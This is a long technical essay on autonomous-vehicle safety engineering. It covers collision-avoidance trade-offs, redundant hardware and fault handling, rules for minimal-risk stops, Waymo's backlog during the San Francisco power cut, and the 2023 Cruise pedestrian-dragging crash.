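Uber's pause was a poor solution to a real problem. A collision-avoidance system that acts on early signs will sometimes brake unnecessarily, but waiting for certainty may leave it too little distance to avoid a crash.

The table compares two speeds and two trigger times for a car heading for a stationary object. The car brakes at 8 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds. The trigger time is the time left before the car would hit the object if it did not slow down.

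| Speed | Trigger | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 1 second | 10 m | 8.25 m | Stops 1.75 m short |
| 36 km/h | 2 seconds | 20 m | 8.25 m | Stops 11.75 m short |
| 72 km/h | 1 second | 20 m | 29 m | Hits at 43 km/h |
| 72 km/h | 2 seconds | 40 m | 29 m | Stops 11 m short |

A one-second trigger that works on a slow street fails at twice the speed, because doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance. The system also needs enough range. The example map in Zoox's 2023 patent is 30 metres square and centred on the car, so it extends 15 metres ahead. That is enough to stop from 36 km/h but only about half the distance the car needs to stop from 72 km/h.

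In Tempe, the woman began to enter the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact. A simple corridor check would not have needed to classify her, but it could hardly have reacted before then. At that point the car was about 28 metres away, roughly the distance it needed to stop with the braking assumed in the table.

Triggering two seconds ahead would prevent all the crashes in the table. But a walking pedestrian covers nearly 3 metres in that time, almost the width of a lane, so at that point someone who will stop at the kerb can look just like someone who will step into the road.

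Even rare mistakes add up because the system checks the road so often. At ten checks a second, it makes 36,000 an hour. If one check in a million wrongly triggers emergency braking, each car will brake for nothing about once every 28 hours of driving, and a fleet of a hundred cars will have three to four such events an hour. Engineers can eliminate many false alarms by requiring a hazard to persist for half a second before the car brakes, but at 72 km/h the car travels another 10 metres in that time.

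False braking is most dangerous when another vehicle is close behind. Suppose a driver follows the robotaxi at 72 km/h, one second behind, and takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the robotaxi brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the driver hits it at a relative speed of 43 km/h, even when braking equally hard. That is as severe as the crash in the table. If the robotaxi brakes at only 4 metres per second squared and the driver still brakes at 8, they avoid a collision with about 11 metres to spare. Gentle braking is therefore a sensible first response to weak evidence. In King and colleagues' design, the main planner can respond this way after a warning, slowing the car before the second system has to brake hard.

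Two Zoox crashes fit this pattern. In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two of its test vehicles, four days apart, after the vehicles braked unnecessarily hard. According to the chronology that Zoox filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, one vehicle braked for a cyclist alongside it in Las Vegas, and the other, in San Francisco, wrongly predicted a collision as a motorcycle came up quickly from behind. The filing attributes the braking to the automated driving system's software but doesn't identify the layer, so the main planner may have been responsible. Zoox updated the software that year and reported no repeats.

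Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. Some of those 25 may have followed needless braking, but the NTSB does not report how many.

### What the two systems share

Zoox's second system has its own perception software but does not appear to have its own sensors. The job advertisement refers to the vehicle's sensor suite, and in Wang and colleagues' design the second system uses a subset of the data that the main one receives. Spray on a lens or heavy rain could therefore blind both. Separate software still helps when the sensors detect someone but the main network misinterprets the data, as happened in Tempe, where the radar and laser scanner both detected the woman.

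The systems may also share the car's estimate of its own position. Wang and colleagues allow the main localization software to supply it, whereas King and colleagues give the second system its own localizer. With a shared estimate, one error could place the corridor beside the stretch of road the car is about to drive over. The corridor also follows the main planner's path, so it helps little if the car strays from that path. As a partial safeguard, Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the car's actual speed, steering and heading with the planned values.

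Systems can also be linked less visibly through their training data. Two networks with different designs can still fail on the same pedestrian if both were trained on recordings that contain few people like her. Zoox's summary of its safety case does not state how much training data its two systems share. The geometric methods protect best against this problem because they can detect that something stands above the road surface without labelled examples of it. They still need a sensor to pick the object up, and a low or distant object may return too few points to stand out from the ground.

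Both systems rely on the same brakes and tires. Zoox's 2021 report describes two electronic units that can each manage the brakes, with a separately controlled parking brake as a backup. This protects against a failed part, but no second system can stop a car faster than its tires allow. The two systems' commands also have to meet somewhere. In King and colleagues' design, a single component receives the chosen path and controls the car, which avoids the conflict that led Volvo and Uber to switch City Safety off. But a fault in that component could block a safe path or let a dangerous one through.

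Zoox already replays recorded drives through its latest software, so it could measure how much protection remains despite this sharing by running the same scenes with the second system on and off and comparing the collisions. Zoox's *Senior Systems Engineer*, another undated job advertisement, lists quantifying the collision-avoidance system's known limitations as a duty, so the company presumably has some figures. Zoox's safety case summary includes neither an on-off comparison nor how often the system intervenes, and Waymo's 2020 description of its backup systems also omits these numbers.

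Outsiders could learn little from an intervention rate alone, because a low rate could mean either that the main planner rarely makes mistakes or that both systems miss the same hazards. They would need separate counts of crashes prevented, needless stops and hazards that both systems missed. *Mosaic* compares results with its checker on and off, but the checker shared its perception with the planners. Volvo simulated a layer with its own sensors, but only on variations of a single crash.

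## Redundant hardware and fault detection

Every check described so far needs a working computer to run it and working brakes to carry out its commands. In an ordinary car, a person can still press the brake pedal or turn the wheel when the electronics fail. Zoox's robotaxi has no brake pedal because Zoox designed it never to have a human driver, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026). NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* excuses the vehicle from parts of eight federal standards, including the one on brakes. Waymo's cars keep their pedals but have nobody in the driver's seat, so both vehicles need backup hardware to take over when a part fails.

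### What each backup can do

The table compares the main backups in Waymo's 2020 safety report with those in Zoox's 2021 report.

| Part that fails | What Waymo's backup does | What Zoox's backup does |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | A second computer, always running, brings the car to a safe stop | Either of two motion units can coordinate steering and speed |
| Brakes | A full second system stops the car | A second controller works alone, with a separate parking brake behind it |
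| Steering | A second motor with its own controller and power supply takes over | The wheels at the other end of the vehicle steer |
| Power | A second source keeps critical systems running | A second main battery runs the whole vehicle |

Most of Waymo's backups are designed to stop the car, while Zoox wants its vehicle to be fail-operational, or able to keep driving after a failure, wherever possible. If one of the Zoox vehicle's two main batteries fails, that battery disconnects itself and the vehicle can finish its trip or return to base. Either battery can power either motor, so if the front battery and rear motor both fail, the rear battery can still power the front motor. If both main batteries fail, 12-volt packs provide enough power for the vehicle to pull over, switch on its hazard lights and open its doors.

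Waymo orders paired brakes and steering because the single systems on the market fail too often for driverless use, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*. Its requirements also cover how well these parts must work after a fault, since a backup brake could otherwise take twice the distance to stop the car.

Waymo's *Building in layers of safety in a self-driving car* (2016) describes a second computer whose only task is to monitor the main computer and to pull over or stop the car if the main computer goes offline. The second computer could avoid stopping in the middle of an intersection, so it must have had some information about the road. Waymo's technology page, which cites more than 200 million miles of driving, still describes a second computer of this kind. The page also lists independent collision-avoidance systems, so Waymo appears to have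 kept the collision-avoidance layer it described in 2020.

Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) compares the company's newest computer to two independent engines that normally run as one unit, with either able to take over if the other develops a fault. Waymo does not state whether the car then finishes its trip. If the two halves normally divide the work, the remaining half would have to drop some tasks or drive the car more slowly. If each half already does all the work, the car could continue as before, but Waymo would be paying for twice the computing power it needs. According to SiliconANGLE, most of Waymo's fleet in August 2026 was still older Jaguars, so a backup that can only stop the car is probably still more common.

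Sensors are harder to duplicate because each type measures something different. The sixth-generation design in Waymo (2024) has 13 cameras, 4 lidars (laser scanners) and 6 radars with overlapping views, while the Jaguars carry 29 cameras. In Waymo (2026), short-range lidars back up the cameras. If a camera fails, a lidar can still measure the distance to a pedestrian, but only another camera can detect the colour of a traffic light.

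When a sensor on Zoox's vehicle degrades, the vehicle can try to clean it, slow down or stop. It normally drives equally well in either direction, so it can also restrict itself to the direction in which the weak sensor matters less. Slowing down helps because a slower car doesn't need to see as far ahead. With a half-second delay and braking at 4 metres per second squared, a car needs 60 metres to stop from 72 km/h. If it can see only 30 metres ahead, it has to slow to about 49 km/h.

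Waymo also duplicates the Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, the wiring that carries control messages, so that the car can pull over if one bus or connector fails. With only one bus, a single broken cable could cut both computers off from both sets of brakes.

### One fault from start to finish

A backup is useful only if it takes over soon enough. ISO 26262 defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time in which a fault could become dangerous if nothing responded. The system has to detect the fault and respond in less time than that.

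Suppose a car's main computer crashes at 72 km/h (20 metres per second) just as the car reaches a bend with a 200-metre radius. The wheels stay pointed straight ahead, so the car drifts towards the outside of the lane, accelerating sideways at 2 metres per second squared. If it started 0.75 metres from the lane line, it crosses the line after about 0.87 seconds, having travelled about 17 metres.

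The backup has to act sooner than that, because it must also cancel the sideways speed the car has built up. If it can slow the drift as quickly as the drift grew, it has to start steering within about 0.61 seconds, or 12 metres. With illustrative timings, the response could go like this:

1. The main computer normally sends the backup a short message, called a heartbeat, every 20 milliseconds. After three fail to arrive, the backup treats the main computer as failed. The car has travelled 1.2 metres.
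2. The backup spends 40 milliseconds checking which brakes, steering and power supplies still work, and selects a response. The car has travelled 2 metres.
3. The brake and steering controllers take 50 milliseconds to switch to the backup's commands and lock out the main computer's. The car has travelled 3 metres.
4. The steering motor takes 100 milliseconds to turn the wheels. The car has travelled 5 metres and drifted about 6 centimetres.
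5. The backup steers the car around the bend and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The car stops 5 seconds and 50 metres later.

The car stays well inside its lane. If the heartbeats came only every quarter of a second, detection alone would take 0.75 seconds, and the car would cross the line before the wheels turned. Restarting the main computer would be far too slow, because the car would travel 100 metres during even a five-second restart.

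Reacting to a single missed heartbeat would save another 40 milliseconds but cause many false alarms. At 50 heartbeats a second, the main computer sends 180,000 an hour. If one in 10,000 arrives late by chance, the backup would take control 18 times an hour and leave the car stopped in traffic each time. Waiting for three missed heartbeats in a row would cut this to about once in 5.6 million hours if the delays were independent. They often aren't, because one overloaded processor can delay several heartbeats in succession.

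A missing heartbeat may mean that one computer has crashed or only that the cable between the two computers has broken. If only the cable has broken, both computers still work and may both send driving commands, so the controllers have to lock one of them out. A second communication path helps distinguish the two faults.

A heartbeat signal shows only that the program sending it is running, so a frozen planner could go unnoticed if another program sends the signal. Engineers therefore add self-tests, such as calculations with known answers, checks for corrupted memory, and counters that reveal a repeated message. Waymo reported in 2020 that its cars ran thousands of checks every second.

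Comparing two duplicate parts can show that one is wrong but not which one. Waymo's two inertial units, which track the car's motion, cross-check each other, and either can take over if the other fails. If one measures a turn and the other doesn't, the car needs further evidence, such as wheel speeds or a self-test, to tell which is right. Zoox's motion units also monitor each other, and Zoox built them from hardware that it considers extremely unlikely to fail undetected.

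The right response depends on the fault. In a 2016 post, Waymo wrote that a car can keep driving with low tyre pressure, but that a failed laser sensor is a reason to stop or pull over. If the automated driving system fails completely, simple lower-level computers apply the brakes, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*. After a milder failure, the normal driving software stays in control and takes the car somewhere suitable, such as a side street where roadside assistance can reach it.

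### Integrity levels, failure analysis and fault injection

Engineers decide how much protection each part needs by rating the hazards its failure could cause. ISO 26262 uses three scales: how severe the injuries could be (S0 to S3), how often the car is in situations where the fault would matter (E0 to E4), and how hard it would be for a driver to keep control (C0 to C3). The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A, the least demanding, to D, or no level if ordinary quality control is enough.

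Suppose a steering fault could kill someone (S3) in everyday driving (E4), but at least 90 percent of drivers could control it (C2). The hazard is rated ASIL C. A robotaxi has no driver to control the fault, so the controllability rating rises to C3 and the hazard to ASIL D. Removing the driver can therefore tighten the requirements for an unchanged part.

ISO 26262 suggests a target for level D of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. For software, whose bugs aren't random in this sense, the level sets how strictly engineers must write and test the code. Engineers have to calculate the hardware failure rate from the failure rates of individual parts, because road testing could hardly confirm it. A fleet of 4,000 cars driving 15 hours a day would need about four and a half years to cover 100 million hours once.

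Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with individual parts. Engineers list each way a part can fail, what would happen to the car and how a monitor would detect the failure. In the traditional version, they score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. The product is useful only for ranking failures. For example, a failure that scores 9, 3 and 4 gets 108 out of a possible 1,000.

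A more quantitative version adds failure rates and diagnostic coverage, the share of failures that monitors catch. If a steering sensor fails 100 times per billion hours and monitors catch 99 percent of those failures, one failure per billion hours goes undetected. Zoox uses this version to check whether its hardware meets its integrity levels, according to the company's summary in CleanTechnica.

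A fault tree works in the opposite direction. It starts with an event such as a complete loss of braking, traces the combinations of failures that could cause it and gives a probability or rate for the event. Suppose each of two brake systems fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both systems, such as water in a shared connector, the car loses all braking about once in 10 million hours. That rate is a thousand times higher than with independent failures and ten times the limit for level D.

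Hidden faults in the backup also make the pair much less reliable. If engineers test the second brake only every 1,000 hours, a fault in it goes unnoticed for 500 hours on average. The car would then lose all braking about once in 20 million hours, even if the two brakes never failed from a shared cause. A robotaxi therefore has to test its backups regularly, including those it has never needed.

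Fault injection tests whether the real system behaves as these analyses assume. Engineers cut a power supply, corrupt a message or freeze a program, then record whether and how quickly the car detects the fault, and whether it responds correctly. Waymo's track tests included loose cables, shorted wires, power loss and software bugs. Aurora runs fault tests on its trucks. Zoox injects faults in software simulations and on hardware in the laboratory, and also tests complete vehicles on a closed course.

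Fault injection testing gives a pass or fail for each fault, a response time and an estimate of diagnostic coverage. If monitors catch all of 1,000 randomly chosen faults, engineers can be 95 percent confident that coverage is at least about 99.7 percent. But this estimate holds only if the injected faults resemble those that occur on the road, and engineers can inject only faults they have thought of.

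### A working computer can still be wrong

Redundant hardware and fault detection are the most conventional part of the safety argument for a robotaxi, since car and aircraft engineers have used these methods for decades. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* argues that traditional, deterministic methods readily suit hardware, but that driving behaviour has to cope with an "infinitely variable set of inputs". Waymo therefore evaluates behaviour mainly with test scenarios and large-scale simulated driving. Waymo's *A blueprint for AV safety* (2023) also separates architectural hazards from behavioural ones.

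Waymo and Zoox both use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method in which engineers look for dangerous interactions between components, including components that all work as designed. STPA produces a list of unsafe situations and safety requirements, but no failure rate.

A backup computer that takes over when the first one crashes doesn't help when the first one is running normally but gives a wrong result. In the earlier example of the pedestrian at the kerb, the heartbeats would still arrive on time and every self-test would pass. A second computer running the same network on the same sensor data would make the same wrong prediction. Fox News made this point about Waymo's new computer, citing a recall of the software in 3,871 vehicles after robotaxis drove into closed freeway construction zones. A spare computer would not have fixed that problem, which was how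 the software handled changing road conditions.

A single bug can also crash both the main computer and its backup if they run identical software. The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up in 1996 after a number too large for its software shut down both inertial units, the backup first and the active one a fraction of a second later. A simple computer that can only stop the car is less likely to share a bug with the main computer, because its program is different and much smaller. Waymo's newer design may let a car do more after a hardware fault, but if both halves run the same software, one bug could stop them both.

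## Choosing where and how to stop

A backup that can only brake stops the car wherever it is. If more of the car still works, the ADS can often reach a safer place to stop, but it has to weigh the danger of driving a damaged car there against the danger of stopping in traffic.

### Five responses and what each needs

| Response | What the car does | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with reduced ability | Drives on, perhaps more slowly or on easier roads | The whole driving stack, with some loss of range or backup |
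| Drive to a safer place | Leaves the freeway or turns into a side street, then parks | The whole stack for several more minutes, plus the map |
| Pull over | Moves to the shoulder or kerb | Side and rear sensing, prediction, planning, steering and brakes |
| Stop in lane | Follows its lane to a gentle halt | Lane position, sensing ahead, steering and brakes |
| Brake at once | Brakes without choosing a new path | Brakes, and enough stability to stay straight |

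According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, the company weighs the relative risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place in each case. Its choice depends on how much has failed and on the traffic around the car. Waymo doesn't publish the weights, so outsiders can't check how the car would choose in a given case. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), published a year earlier by an industry group, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, similarly relates the stopping behaviour to the condition of the vehicle and its surroundings.

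Pulling over is a demanding manoeuvre. The car has to find a free stretch of kerb, detect any cyclist coming up on the inside, predict whether the driver behind will leave room, and plan a path across the bike lane. Learned software, which nobody can prove correct, does most of this. Stopping in lane requires much less of that software and braking at once requires almost none, so the gentlest responses rely on it most.

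That is acceptable when a power supply has failed and the driving software is healthy. It is much less acceptable when the software has misjudged the car's surroundings, as in the Cruise crash of October 2023.

Robotaxis pull over at every drop-off, and Fox News notes that a Waymo passenger can ask the car to pull over at any point in a trip. Nearly all of these stops happen with every sensor working, so a developer who wants to rely on the maneuver as a fallback has to test it separately with each important sensor disabled.

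### Weighing moving against standing

The choice comes down to expected harm, the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by how bad it is. For any maneuver that ends in a stop:

H = M + s·T

- H is the total expected harm.
- M is the expected harm while the car is still moving towards its stopping place.
- s is the expected harm for each minute it stands there.
- T is the number of minutes until it drives away or someone removes it.

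Suppose a robotaxi loses the sensors on its right side, so it may not detect a cyclist or a car there. It can stop in its lane or pull over to the right, and either way it will stay there for 20 minutes. The figures below, invented for illustration, are expected serious injuries per million such stops.

| Road | Maneuver | M | s per minute | H after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City street | Stop in lane | 5 | 2 | 45 |
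| City street | Pull over | 100 | 0.1 | 102 |
| Freeway | Stop in lane | 50 | 100 | 2,050 |
| Freeway | Pull over | 300 | 5 | 400 |

On the city street, the car should stop in its lane, because other drivers approach slowly and can steer around it, while pulling over would mean crossing a bike lane blind. On the freeway, it should pull over, even though doing so is three times as dangerous as in the city, because a car stopped in a fast lane is so likely to cause a severe crash.

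The result is sensitive to T, the time the car will stand. Pulling over becomes the better choice when T exceeds 50 minutes in the city, or less than three minutes on the freeway. T can't be known when the car chooses, because it depends on how quickly someone answers the car's request for help or comes to collect it.

The best choice also depends on the fault. If the right-hand sensors still worked and M for the city pull-over were 10, the total for pulling over would fall to 12, making it clearly the better option. But if the car wrongly judges that those sensors work, it will use 10 for M when the true value is 100, choose to pull over, and more than double the expected harm.

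### What the rules require

Regulators mostly require that the car be able to stop safely and let the manufacturer choose where. The UN rules adopted in June 2026 set common safety requirements and a shared validation method, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists them in two forms, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Countries that apply Regulation No. 185 use it to approve vehicles and recognise one another's approvals, while countries bound by the agreement behind Technical Regulation No. 26 decide through their own procedures how much of it to adopt.

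The UN's term is "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed guide to the rules, explains that they specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how or where. The car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights flashing. The guide's examples include both stopping in lane and driving to the nearest parking spot, which lie near opposite ends of the range above.

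SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed firmer wording for when a car leaves its ODD. The car would have to aim for a safe location and obey traffic rules in stopping there, whether or not someone on board could take over. SAE also pointed out a gap in the reporting duty, beyond the unsafe stopping places mentioned earlier. As GlobalAutoRegs records, the draft did not require a report when the car came into conflict with other road users on its way to the stop. Regulators could therefore miss a dangerous maneuver if the car ended up stopping in a safe place.

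The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles. As adopted, it is more specific than the UN text. The car should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, though it may brake harder after a severe failure. It should stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. It may move again only once its own checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone.

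The United States has no federal standard for where or how a robotaxi should stop. It is a party to the agreement behind the global technical regulation, but that does not make the text US law. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked the public whether the draft would conflict with US standards or slow innovation, and explained that a country unable to adopt a regulation can notify the UN forum in writing.

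Two days after the UN vote, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, its proposed national review programme for automated vehicles, and proposed changes to the 1995 brake standard, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes the agency's work that year as part of a broader effort to reduce regulation of manufacturers. Some states go further, with Arizona requiring a driverless car to reach a minimal risk condition after a failure and California requiring robotaxi companies to report long stops.

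ISO 23793-1, the standard on minimal-risk maneuvers, is voluntary. A catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *ISO 23793-1:2024*, recommends it to test laboratories and regulators as well as manufacturers. This first part of the standard covers a straight stop, in which the car only brakes, and an in-lane stop, in which it also steers. It does not cover pulling over to the shoulder, which is harder.

Uber, which now offers other companies' robotaxis through its app, asks each partner for a safety plan and an on-site demonstration, then for monthly figures on collisions, traffic citations and complaints (Uber, 2025). It assesses fault management, minimum risk conditions and remote assistance, among other topics, but prescribes no single standard or metric. The partner remains responsible for whether the car is safe enough to drive in public. Uber judges whether a partner's submission is credible but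 does not verify the evidence behind it, so its approval is weak evidence that a robotaxi stops well.

### Remote assistance

Once a robotaxi has stopped, someone has to get it moving again or take it away. Waymo's cars can send remote staff a question, often with several possible answers. The staff member picks one, and the ADS can accept or reject it, according to a company statement in The Autopian's *A Lot Of The Reactions To Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention*. If the car still can't proceed, Waymo sends people to retrieve it.

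Remote staff don't watch every car continuously, so they usually provide help only when the car requests it. Like fallback, remote help therefore offers little protection against a misjudgement the car doesn't detect.

Relying on remote staff also limits a stopped car's independence. Waymo wrote in 2020 that its cars do not need a constant connection to operate safely. That can be true of stopping, since the car can brake without outside help, but a car waiting for remote staff to answer will block the lane until they do.

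### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before going. The company had introduced these checks during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up and some cars waited at intersections.

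Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars detected the first dark signals around noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and directed its cars to park or return to their depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that met California's definition of a stoppage, which is a stop of at least two minutes that a car cannot end without outside help. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car later drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops for ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that figure counts stops, and one car could stop several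 times. The authority also reported at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage.

Most of these stops were probably not minimal-risk maneuvers under ISO's definition, since the cars later drove on. Nothing had broken, and Waymo had designed the cars to handle dark traffic signals. Each car was following a rule to wait when unsure, which was sensible for any one car.

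Waiting stopped being safe because all the cars relied on the same remote staff. Waymo doesn't publish how many staff it has, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 800 cars share 20 staff who take 30 seconds over each request, so the team can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car asks for help once an hour, about 13 requests arrive every minute and few cars have to wait. But suppose the traffic signals go dark and each car needs help again after every 10 minutes of driving. Then 400 moving cars are enough to keep all the staff busy, and the other 400 stand in the road, each waiting about 10 minutes for an answer.

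In the formula for expected harm, T now depends on what the rest of the fleet is doing. A car that chooses its stop as if help were a minute away will choose badly when hundreds of others have made the same choice. The formula also leaves out harm to people far from the car, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes cases from fire department records in which stopped robotaxis obstructed emergency responders. An ambulance encountered a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo fully blocked a street that a fire crew needed to reach a working fire, although the city had already sent robotaxi companies two messages to avoid the area. A dispatcher who called about it was still on hold 21 minutes after the first message.

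The third case is harder to explain by the backlog. Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo to make room for other crews. By Waymo's account, requests began to overwhelm its staff more than two and a half hours later.

Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. Stopped Waymos also blocked city transit vehicles in seven reported incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA warns that its records undercount such incidents, because staff had more urgent work, and that it is hard to separate the effect of the robotaxis from that of the outage. Even so, the city logged 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m.,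 after Waymo had suspended its service, which stops new trips but leaves cars on the street that still need somewhere to go.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) emphasised a different danger, that robotaxis might lose contact with remote staff, since the outage had also disrupted cellular networks. In its filing, Waymo instead blames the number of requests. The long holds on the hotline support Waymo's explanation, because the dispatchers got through and then waited for help. A wider failure of the phone network could still produce the same result, even without a backlog of requests.

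Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This should help in the next power cut, but more cars will also cross dark intersections relying on their own software, without the human check that Waymo previously considered prudent. At a hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA, the company apologised and described extra training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it has for each car.

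An earthquake could stop cars for many reasons at once, including blocked roads and lost connections, and a fix for dark signals would address only one of them. Koopman told Insurance Journal (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now require proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that scale with a company's fleet size, and to test them in joint exercises. Waymo told the commission that the outage had raised no safety issue for the current rulemaking to address. The city has the stronger case, because the wait for help depends on the ratio of staff to cars, and a company can double its fleet without changing the cars.

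## The Cruise crash of October 2023, in which pulling over caused harm

Cruise's November 2022 safety report set out how its cars would respond to malfunctions. It sorted malfunctions into five "degraded states", ranked by how much driving ability the car had left to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise (2024), a filing to California's utilities commission, reproduces the scheme and contains two investigations that Cruise paid for. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash in a report that Cruise released with redactions.

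| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Keeps working until the end of the day |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| 3 | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually using the backup system, steering clear of places such as intersections |
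| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

All five states begin with a malfunction, so they don't cover a car whose parts all work but whose software has misjudged the road. Collisions came under a separate protocol, and most public information about it comes from Exponent. An earlier GM safety report also listed fallback and post-crash behaviour as separate elements.

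Cruise pointed to testing as evidence of how well its cars drove. When it applied in December 2022 to serve all of San Francisco at any hour, it cited nearly five million miles of driving, over 600,000 of them driverless, along with closed-course tests and simulation (Cruise, 2022). Cruise (2023) reported that its cars had covered a million driverless miles by February 2023.

Cruise was also under pressure to get its stopped cars out of the way. The City and County of San Francisco (2023) had complained that Cruise cars were failing in travel lanes, in what it called minimal risk condition events, and that crews had to retrieve them. In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the cars braked too hard or became immobilised (*ODI Resume*, 2024). Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that such criticism may have led Cruise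 to make its cars pull over immediately after some collisions. That is plausible, but the published part of Exponent's analysis gives only the maneuver's aim, which was to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic.

### The crash second by second

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light to cross Market Street in San Francisco. It was in the right-hand lane, with a human-driven Nissan to its left. The light turned green and both cars accelerated. A woman then began to cross the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

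The table combines Exponent's timings with Koopman's timeline. Zero is the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The woman enters the crosswalk; the Cruise car is moving at 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane; the car has reached 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 s | She stops in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking; the Cruise car is at 17.6 mph |
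| −2.0 s | The Cruise software loses its steady track of her |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead; the car is at 18.4 mph |
| −0.41 s | The collision checker predicts an impact |
| −0.25 s | The software sends braking and steering commands at 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
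| 1.83 s | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 s | A wheel-rotation mismatch triggers a degraded state |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

When the car moved again to pull over, it dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

### Prediction and braking before the impact

The prediction network correctly predicted that the woman would be out of the Cruise car's lane before the car arrived. By −4.8 seconds, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the planner only checked whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's own. It did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might hit her, so it had no basis for slowing the car in case she landed in its path.

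Within a second after the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car's software was classifying and tracking her only intermittently. It last recognised her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her.

The collision checker issued its warning 0.37 seconds after the pedestrian landed in the lane, and braking commands followed 0.16 seconds later. If the commands had gone out with the warning, the impact speed could have been roughly 3 mph lower, assuming braking at 8 metres per second squared. That might have reduced her injuries, but the car would still have hit her.

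The car finally braked because it detected occupied space ahead. The software couldn't reliably classify the object there, but it treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. Koopman counts this precaution among the things that went right, but it came too late. The car slowed by only 0.5 mph before the impact and did most of its braking afterwards. Reacting sooner to unidentified objects would also have meant braking more often for objects that weren't there, a trade-off that every collision-avoidance layer faces.

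### The two errors behind the pull-over

After the impact, a collision detection system determined what the car did next. It estimated the severity of the collision from the type of object involved and the part of the car that had been hit. The system treated every object other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable road user, so its failure to recognise the woman made no difference at this stage. However, it misidentified the part of the car that had been hit, which did affect the estimate.

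To locate the impact, the system used tracking data from just before contact. By then the woman was so close to the front of the car that its lidars could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The tracking data placed her beside the car, so the system recorded a side collision. That called for a milder response, an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over. A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop.

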